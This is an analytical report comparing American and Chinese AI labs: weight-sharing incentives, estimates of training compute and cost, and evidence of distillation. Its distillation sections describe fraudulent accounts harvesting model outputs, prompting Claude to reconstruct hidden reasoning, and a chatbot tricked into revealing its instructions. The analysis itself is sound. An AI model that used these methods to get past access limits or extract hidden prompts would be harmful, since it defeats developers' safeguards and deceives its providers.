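Sharing also brings better engineering, because a developer that publishes early can expect others to test and improve its ideas. Every lab that White visited cited DeepSeek's innovations, particularly GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that many had adopted. Interconnects traced the attention design in Kimi K3 to Gated Delta Networks, a method introduced in late 2024. Alibaba uses a related design in Qwen, and Nvidia uses a similar hybrid in Nemotron.

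Even so, developers choose what to share. White writes that the labs ask which parts to open and when. In the *Cartography* interviews, someone from Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, complained that DeepSeek releases weights but withholds its datasets and training frameworks.

Publishing also wins official approval. Luong describes local governments offering to cut some data centres' power bills by up to half, and a national plan of August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source. But that was a year and a half after DeepSeek published R1, and according to Interconnects it was the first known public comment on open-source AI from a senior leader. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that state support was a substantial cause but not the only one, and that the support may not last.

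Chinese officials who welcome published weights may still object to other ways for AI technology to leave the country. In April 2026, as White recounts, Chinese regulators ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that was founded by Chinese engineers and had moved to Singapore. The government has since drafted export controls on some AI technologies.

### What American leaders protect

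Revenue is the simplest reason for leading US developers to keep their models' weights private. Once a model's weights are public, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of renting those chips. When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios argues that their valuations depend on frontier AI remaining scarce.

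The threat to revenue is easy to exaggerate. Taboga found that use of closed models kept growing in the eighteen months after R1, although use of open and Chinese models rose sharply. Besides weights, customers pay for reliable service, contracts they trust and software that fits what they already use. In the example above, this would make the lost share of revenue smaller for a leader with good products. But publishing its best model would make sense only if the leader kept nearly all its revenue. With a benefit of 50 and revenue of 1,000, it could afford to lose only 5%.

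Secrecy also slows imitation. Luong argues that American developers have strong incentives to treat their training know-how, infrastructure and choice of data as trade secrets, and that closed weights help protect them. These developers also have a lot of spending to recover. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion in capital investments in 2025, compared with an estimate of less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. Fear of imitation may also explain why developers hide parameter counts. A competitor could use the count to estimate what a model costs to run, and large customers could use it to work out how much room there is for a discount.

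Developers also cite security and misuse. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), some closed developers have warned that users can strip the safeguards from open models, and that nobody can fix a flaw in every downloaded copy. A closed developer can also give a model to defenders first, which is no longer possible once the weights are published. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models such a release as a game in which defenders get the new model while attackers still have the previous one, which gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. The paper compares the game's prediction with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

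People disagree about how much danger this avoids. Interconnects argued in July that releasing the weights of Claude Mythos would have done relatively minor harm, though it also favored keeping the best closed models several months ahead of open ones because stronger and riskier models are coming. Even a serious danger would justify withholding only dangerous weights and perhaps some methods, since a parameter count would hardly help anyone build a weapon or attack a bank.

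Legal risk, mainly from copyright lawsuits, may explain why American developers say little about their training data. But Chinese developers are about as vague about theirs, so legal risk can't explain why they publish so much else.

### Nationality or market position

Some American developers publish weights and some Chinese ones withhold them, so nationality alone does not decide the matter. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under a permissive licence, and Google publishes its Gemma models. Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, made its debut with an open-weight model. Nvidia keeps adding to its open Nemotron family in the hope that more AI use will sell more chips. In China, TikTok's owner ByteDance has generally kept its leading models closed. Alibaba long sold its largest models only through its cloud service, and has since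 opened some flagships and kept others closed. Tencent fits the national pattern better. Taboga lists Tencent's Hy models among China's high-quality open-weight releases, and Tencent had one of the top five models on OpenRouter.

Market position explains most of these cases. OpenAI and Google gave away models that competed with free alternatives and kept their highest-earning models closed. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) likewise describes major firms that release only lightweight or older models. Thinking Machines, like Moonshot, needed attention, and Nvidia earns its money from chips rather than models.

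Being behind isn't enough to make a company publish, though. In July, Interconnects ranked Moonshot third among developers by the strength of their best models, ahead of SpaceXAI, Meta and Google, which all kept their leading models closed. Meta is the strongest counterexample. It made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 but, while still behind the leaders, introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

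Xu and colleagues offer a possible explanation in a two-period economic model. A developer sets its fee and its degree of openness, and a business customer spends effort adapting the developer's AI model to its product. A competitor then arrives, and the customer may switch. Experience with the first AI model makes it easier to keep using, but the developer's openness also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt.

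If this experience matters little, the developer can't keep the customer, so it opens fully and charges a high fee while it can. If experience matters more, the developer restricts openness to stop the customer leaving. If it matters a great deal, the customer is likely to stay, so the developer cuts its fee and becomes somewhat more open. A company can therefore become more closed as its hold on customers strengthens, even if its model isn't the best. This could describe Meta, but Xu and colleagues don't test it. Their "openness" covers documentation and tools as well as weights, and their fully open developer charges a high fee, which few Chinese developers do.

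National policy still matters at the margin. Suppose subsidies and official goodwill add $20 million to the follower's benefit in the earlier example. The break-even revenue then rises from $167 million to $233 million, which is enough to sway a company with revenue near that level but not one earning $1 billion. Official encouragement clearly isn't an order, since Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max four months after Xi's speech.

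Nationality also affects a company's market position. American export controls leave Chinese developers with fewer chips for serving customers, and foreign businesses may hesitate to send them data. Both problems make open weights more attractive to a Chinese company than to an American one of the same size and ability. Market position still predicts what a company will publish better than nationality does, and nationality matters mainly because so many Chinese developers are challengers.

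### Which models stay unpublished

Each motive gives a developer reason to hide different things, so the resulting errors include both overestimates and underestimates. The table lists the most likely errors.

| Motive | What probably stays hidden | Likely error by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, US leaders | Weights, size and running cost | Wrong estimates of compute and efficiency, in either direction |
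| Fear of imitation, US leaders | Methods, and perhaps the strongest model for a time | US lead looks too small |
| Misuse, US leaders | Models that are unusually good at hacking or biology | US lead looks too small, mainly in those fields |
| Legal exposure, both sides | Sources of training data | No clear direction |
| Reputation and recruitment, Chinese challengers | Failed experiments and unflattering inputs | Chinese efficiency looks too high |
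| Rising revenue, Chinese companies | Weights of the best-selling flagships | Chinese ability looks too low to anyone who counts only open models |
| Official approval, China | Anything that officials consider too sensitive | Chinese ability looks too low |

For now, the internal gap between the two countries is probably larger than the public one. American leaders can earn good money from the models they have already released, so they can hold back a stronger one while they test it or restrict it to selected users. A Chinese challenger that waits loses attention to the next challenger. The American lag *a* is therefore probably longer than the Chinese lag *c*, which makes the internal gap, *g* + *a* − *c*, larger than the public gap, *g*. This is only an inference from incentives, and it would weaken if Chinese companies became rich enough to wait or if their government began holding models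 back.

Efficiency estimates probably err in China's favour. A company that publishes to impress recruits and investors will describe its successful training run and the tricks that made it cheap, but it has much less reason to add up the cost of its failed runs. Outsiders then compare the reported cost of the successful run with a guess about an American model, which may be too high or too low.

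Interconnects observes that developers also have an incentive to hype what their models can do, and an American company about to sell shares gains if investors believe it has something much better in reserve. Grossman's argument doesn't apply to hints about unreleased models, because it covers only claims that buyers can check. Outsiders should give such hints much less weight than results they can verify, such as a proof or a working program.

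## Estimating training compute and cost from unequal disclosures

The usual rule for estimating the computing behind a model's pretraining is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations (FLOP), *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from simple counting. When a model predicts a token, it multiplies an input by each active weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. The training software then has to calculate how the error depends on each weight and on each input, which takes about four more.

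DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, so

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, required about 9.7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations by this rule, three times as many as V3. V4-Flash required 2.5 × 10²⁴, fewer than V3. Using V4-Pro's total parameters by mistake would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, more than thirty times too high. The rule also leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with each other in attention, which is usually small unless the training texts are very long.

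### What the weights can confirm

Anyone who downloads a model can check *N*. The files show how many parameters the model has, how its layers fit together and how many experts it uses for each token. They also show the precision of the published weights, or how many bits store each one. Precision doesn't change the operation count, but it affects the cost, because Nvidia's recent chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

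Outsiders have to rely on the developer for *D*, the number of training tokens, because a file of weights is the same size after one trillion tokens as after thirty trillion. If DeepSeek had left a fifth of V4-Pro's tokens out of its report, the compute estimate would be a fifth too low and the model would look more efficient than it is.

The V3 estimate can be partly checked because DeepSeek also reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by that time gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. This is a believable rate, at 35% of the chip's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic and 17% of its maximum in 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. If DeepSeek had reported a sixth as many hours for the same number of tokens, its chips would have had to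 run faster than their maximum speed. The check wouldn't catch a developer that understated both tokens and chip-hours by the same proportion, and it can't be done for V4 because DeepSeek's report gave no chip-hours.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule covers one successful pretraining run. Reinforcement learning adds more compute, and its share varies a lot. MiniMax put it at 20% of pretraining compute for M4. The same share would add 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations to V4-Pro's total, bringing it to 1.2 × 10²⁵. For R1, the added training took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3.

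Generating synthetic data also takes compute. A model uses about two operations per active parameter to generate a token, so one of V4-Pro's size needs roughly 10²³ operations to generate a trillion tokens. That is only 1% of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, but the amount rises quickly if the developer discards most of the text or uses a much bigger model to generate it. When the text comes from a competitor's model, through distillation, the calculation omits the compute used to develop that model.

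No formula gives the compute used for experiments and failed runs. Before a developer settles on a design such as V4's attention, it has to train many smaller models to see what works. It may also have to repeat part of the main run after a loss spike, and *D* presumably counts the repeated tokens only once.

### Estimates for closed models

Without *N* and *D*, outsiders can start from the hardware:

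*C* = chips × seconds × maximum speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their maximum speed that chips reach in practice. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 16-bit arithmetic. Developers of closed models seldom confirm any of these inputs. Outsiders usually assume that training runs for the largest models last three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

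Another route starts from prices. An analyst subtracts a guess at the developer's profit margin from the price per token and works out how large a model could run for what is left. The analyst then assumes that the developer used some typical number of training tokens, *r*, for each active parameter. Since *D* = *rN*, the rule becomes

*C* ≈ 6 × *r* × *N*²

Because the compute estimate now depends on *N* squared, a guess for *N* that is 50% too high makes the estimate 2.25 times the true value, even if *r* is right. If the price doesn't help either, analysts reason by analogy with an older model or a competitor's model.

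Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, publishes compute estimates with a confidence label for each model. A few of its entries show how much these estimates depend on what developers disclose.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
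| Qwen3-235B-A22B, July 2025 (Alibaba) | Open | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | Closed | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-5.2; Claude Opus 4.5; Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | No figure | Unknown |

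Confidence in a compute estimate depends mostly on how open the model is, whatever its country. Alibaba's open Qwen3 has 22 billion active parameters and, by Alibaba's account, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives the 4.8 × 10²⁴ in the table. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is closed, and its estimate has the same confidence label as GPT-5's.

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 150.0 and 148.2, but on the estimates in the table, OpenAI used 11.4 times as much compute as Moonshot. If the GPT-5 estimate is 50% too high, the true number is 4.4 × 10²⁵ and the ratio falls to 7.6. If the estimate is twice the true number, the ratio is 5.7. Kimi K2.5 also came out more than five months later, when methods had improved. If the compute needed for a given score fell threefold each year, a hypothetical rate, the delay would account for a factor of 1.7 and the ratio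 of 7.6 would drop to about 4.5. Moonshot still looks more efficient, but by much less than a factor of 11.4.

The figure for Grok 4 implies that xAI used 86 times as much compute as Moonshot for a slightly lower score. xAI may have been wasteful, or the estimate may be badly wrong, and the table doesn't show which.

### Anthropic's correction

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), giving outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, as IT之家's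 *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported. The limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes as a hobby, revised his own estimate in a reply to backslashN. He had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, for which the price-based formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic's statement, he guessed 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter as much. To keep the new guess consistent with Anthropic's prices and margins, he also had to assume much lower chip utilisation than before. Both sets of assumptions fitted what outsiders could see, and only the company's own statement favoured the smaller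 estimate.

The word "most" in the statement leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, the largest Claude models, may well have needed more than 10²⁶. He also suspects that Anthropic made some models by continuing the training of earlier ones, in which case their totals depend on whether the earlier training is included. Anthropic hasn't published exact figures that anyone could check.

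Anthropic also had a policy reason to make the statement. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for regulating frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it to 10²⁵. But McCandlish conceded that disclosure would help competitors, and that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because it believes its training is more efficient than theirs. These concessions make the statement more credible than an ordinary boast about efficiency. With the lower threshold, a small omission from reported compute could also change which side of it a model falls on. V4-Pro is just below 10²⁵ on pretraining alone, and would cross it if reinforcement learning added as little as 4%.

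Anthropic may need a lot of compute overall even if each model takes little to train. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about seventy times the cost of that run. Serving customers uses a lot of this compute, but 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

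### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

OpenAI published how well its pretraining had worked, but not how much compute it used. It reported loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average of −log *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens, since *e*^0.91 ≈ 2.5. A loss of 0.76 is equivalent to a choice among about 2.1.

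OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that this record gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. He wants developers to use loss in setting common limits on their progress.

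METR analysed the record two days after OpenAI published it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly four to ten times.

This could mean that pretraining research has sped up enormously. A more mundane explanation, from gw, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research it had accumulated. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. On a single line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November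 2026, loss falls by about 0.041 a year, nearly twice METR's earlier rate but only about a quarter of its later one.

Anthropic's record also supports gw's explanation, at least partly. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Kaplan cautioned in Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Loss fell by 0.018 a year in the first period and 0.031 a year in the second. Anthropic's pretraining sped up much less than OpenAI's, so much of OpenAI's sharp turn probably reflects its own history. Measurement may also have contributed. Mowshowitz mentions a possible effect from OpenAI's change in how it splits text into tokens, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

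Outsiders can't work backwards from loss to compute either. In a typical scaling law,

*L* = *E* + *k* / *C*ᵃ

where *L* is loss and *E* is a floor that no amount of compute can beat. Suppose that *a* is 0.1 and loss falls from 0.90 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.5, the part above it shrinks from 0.40 to 0.26, which takes about 74 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.2, it takes only about nine times as much. OpenAI hasn't published its floor, and better methods could replace some or all of the extra compute anyway.

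Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning at all. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's analysis shows the mismatch too, since improvement in loss sped up in 2026 but improvement in the index didn't. METR has since suggested, as an explanation, that models differ in how well they use long answers, though Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is still a hypothesis.

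Even here the two sides have unequal information. DeepSeek published V3's weights from before post-training, so OpenAI could measure V3's loss on OpenAI's private code, after adjusting for how each model splits text into tokens. DeepSeek can't test OpenAI's pretrained models at all.

### What DeepSeek's training cost

DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, $5.576 million, comes from the V3 report of December 2024. The company counted 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, including post-training and a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data.

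The lower figure, $294,000, comes from a paper on R1 that DeepSeek published in *Nature* in September 2025. That figure covers 147,000 chip-hours at the same price. It excludes the cost of training V3, the model from which R1 was developed. Including V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million.

Both figures are reasonable answers to a narrow question. V3's chip-hours fit its size and token count, and $2 an hour was a plausible rental price. But commentators treated the cost of a final run as the cost of developing a model, or even of running the company. In January 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 290 times the V3 figure, and that operating them would cost another $944 million. This estimate is much less certain than the V3 calculation because it depends on a guess about DeepSeek's chip stock. It also covers more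 than V3, because DeepSeek could use the same servers for other models and for customers.

$1.6 billion spread over four years is $400 million a year, and V3's final run would be 1.4% of that. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much compute went into experiments and abandoned runs. If they took ten times as much as the final run, V3 cost about $60 million in total, and if they took thirty times as much, about $170 million.

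Comparing one company's annual budget with the cost of another's training run can be badly misleading. Anthropic's annualised spending on compute, nearly $40 billion, is about 7,000 times the reported cost of DeepSeek's V3. But a run of 10²⁶ operations, at about $140 million, costs 25 times as much as V3's, and the ratio between the two companies' annual totals is about 100. These comparisons are rough, since the DeepSeek figures are almost two years older, but most of the difference between 25 and 7,000 comes from comparing a whole budget with a single run.

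If its chips ran at the same speed as V3's and cost the same to rent, V4-Pro's pretraining took about 7.9 million chip-hours and cost about $16 million. Newer chips or a less efficient setup could easily change these estimates.

### Which way the errors point

The errors on the two sides multiply. Someone who compares efficiency usually divides an estimate of American compute by a reported Chinese figure. If the American estimate is *u* times the true amount, and the Chinese figure covers only a share *p* of the true amount, then

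apparent ratio = true ratio × *u* / *p*

If an American estimate is 50% too high (*u* = 1.5) and a Chinese report covers 80% of the work (*p* = 0.8), the Chinese developer looks almost twice as efficient as it is. If both errors applied to GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, the true ratio would be about 6 rather than 11.4. If the American estimate were about four times too high (*u* ≈ 4), as Nesov's first guess appears to have been, the exaggeration would be fivefold. The exaggeration can be far larger for cost, because a final run may be only a few percent of what a developer spends on research.

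Estimates for some American models could instead be too low if analysts leave out a long reinforcement learning phase. Anthropic's statement applies only to Anthropic, so OpenAI, Google and xAI may have used more compute than outsiders think. Still, Anthropic's correction was downwards, and the omissions in DeepSeek's cost figures all make its models look cheaper. The overall error therefore most likely makes Chinese developers look more efficient, relative to American ones, than they are.

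Some of Chinese developers' apparent efficiency advantage may be real. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B both have open weights, came out within two weeks of each other in 2025 and took almost the same compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Alibaba's model scores 145.8 on the capabilities index and OpenAI's 140.8, a lead that doesn't depend on an inflated guess about a closed American model. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to give away its best methods, so one pair of models isn't enough to establish which country's developers train more efficiently.

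## Distillation and chips missing from the Chinese reports

Chinese developers' reports often leave out two inputs that matter a great deal for judging how well the developers could do alone: the training material they took from American models and the chips they trained on. American officials have made accusations about both. On distillation, there is fairly good evidence that some companies collected American models' answers in bulk, but much less evidence of how far those answers helped. The public evidence about restricted chips is thin.

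### What a rival's answers can teach

Distillation works best with access to the stronger model's internals. DeepSeek trained V4 on the full next-token probabilities of its own specialist models, whereas a competitor's API normally returns only text. If a specialist model gave one word a 60% chance and another 30%, V4 was trained on both numbers. A model distilled through an API would be trained only on the word that was generated.

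Text alone is still useful for distillation. A Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), described a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

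American developers often hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which can be more useful for training another model than answers alone. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which provides scores for reinforcement learning. Other developers may collect tasks written by another company's model and train their own models on them. A model trained to copy answers tends to copy the mistakes too, but one trained on tasks with checkable solutions can in principle surpass the model that wrote the tasks.

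Distillation can't replace the rest of training. Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges between Moonshot and Claude. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, Moonshot collected 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.02% as many as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. A developer would still have to pretrain a capable model first. The copied answers would matter mostly in post-training, where a few thousand good examples can make a difference.

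### The evidence from American developers

Early suspicions rested on what DeepSeek's chatbot revealed about itself. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* recounts that the security company Wallarm tricked the chatbot into disclosing its instructions and thought they hinted at knowledge transferred from OpenAI's models. This is weak evidence, because the web contains plenty of text by ChatGPT and any model trained on the web may learn from it.

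In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers from its models, according to Just Security. Anthropic published more detail on 23 February, attributing over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It matched internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, and traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

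Anthropic was in a good position to know who was asking and what they asked for. But it couldn't see what the companies did with the answers, and outsiders can't check its logs. It also used the findings to argue for export controls, which it already supported.

### The government's accusations

In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios alleged that the company had targeted Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

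Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his reply, along with experts who called the accusations reckless and pointed out that a model's output has no copyright. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the analyst scaling01 (2026), puts the gap between the two launches at 37 days.

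Both intervals are too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and then finish its post-training, but either could be long enough to add Fable's answers near the end. Collecting 3.4 million exchanges in 37 days would require about 92,000 a day. Anthropic found one network of resellers running more than 20,000 accounts at once, which would need fewer than five exchanges per account each day to reach that total. Xian's reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that Moonshot copied K3 wholesale, but not to the claim that Fable's answers contributed to it.

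On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, repeated the claim about Fable 5 and K3, and alleged that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens of GPT-5.5's output.

Parts of this advisory conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models to train V3 and R1, which it released in December 2024 and January 2025, but most of the twelve came out later. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) dates GPT-5 to August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, since The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek built V3.1, V3.2 and an updated R1 on the original V3 design.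 But they also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure covers only the original V3, which DeepSeek can't have trained with models that didn't exist yet.

Such data may cost little anyway. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the 6.8 billion tokens in the Moonshot example would cost about $100,000. The large cost missing from the Chinese reports is the research behind the teacher model, which the American developer paid for.

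The list for Moonshot has 18 entries, including gpt-oss-20b, an openly licensed model. Using that model is hardly comparable to opening thousands of fraudulent accounts. The agencies also wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software development, so not all of a Chinese company's traffic to American models is distillation.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies inferred the Chinese government's awareness of the campaigns without presenting direct evidence that it directed them. This gap and the dating errors make the advisory a poor basis for judging how much distillation contributed, but they don't clear the companies, because the dating errors don't affect Anthropic's own observations.

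### The replies, and how much distillation explains

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. A year earlier, DeepSeek had told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3, the model underlying R1, had trained on web pages, some of which contained text from such models. DeepSeek's answer covers R1 as first released, but not V4 or what the company did with the answers it collected from Claude.

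Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at meetings with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters. Anthropic also describes distillation as a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, but objects to competitors using it without permission.

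Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. Chinese researchers sometimes describe it openly. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers explained how they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. But these accounts of small models don't show what the flagship models were trained on, and DeepSeek didn't name the datasets behind V4.

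The people Reuters interviewed disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, but the second account fits the public record better. Outsiders can inspect the designs of V4 and K3, and other developers have adopted some of DeepSeek's methods, which suggests that the methods work. Moonshot claims in the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), its technical report, that K3's architecture and its improved "training and data recipes" together made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. Outsiders can study the architecture in the weights, but the data recipe could include almost anything, including distilled data.

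The pace of Chinese progress doesn't show how much distillation contributed to it. By scaling01's estimate, the leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. However, scaling01 warns that picking out the two fastest-growing Chinese developers exaggerates the trend. Large-scale distillation could produce this pattern, but so could the advantage of following developers who have already found what works, or heavy training on the kinds of tasks the index rewards. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models, which only the developers could do.

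### Kimi K3 and the cyber tests

Kimi K3's uneven abilities offer indirect evidence of distillation. It did well on general tests in July, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing centres, found it far behind the leading American models at hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the contrast. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so if Moonshot trained K3 heavily on Claude's answers, it would have collected many examples of ordinary programming but few of serious hacking. The testers had turned off the American models' filters, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

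Several other explanations work about as well, including the usual delay between closed and open models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that earlier open models performed at the level of closed models released four to seven months before them. At that pace, K3 would be expected to match closed models released between mid-December and mid-March. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found it to be a step up from earlier models. A model with the usual delay would therefore have looked unusually weak in July, whether or not its developer had copied anything. AISI had already cautioned that its earlier results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

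K3 was also weak in mathematics. Early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Developers have little reason to make safety filters block mathematics, so filtered answers can't easily explain this weakness. Moonshot may have trained K3 less on both mathematics and cybersecurity. The 35 benchmark results it published for K3 include no cybersecurity tests and, in scaling01's view, no serious mathematics.

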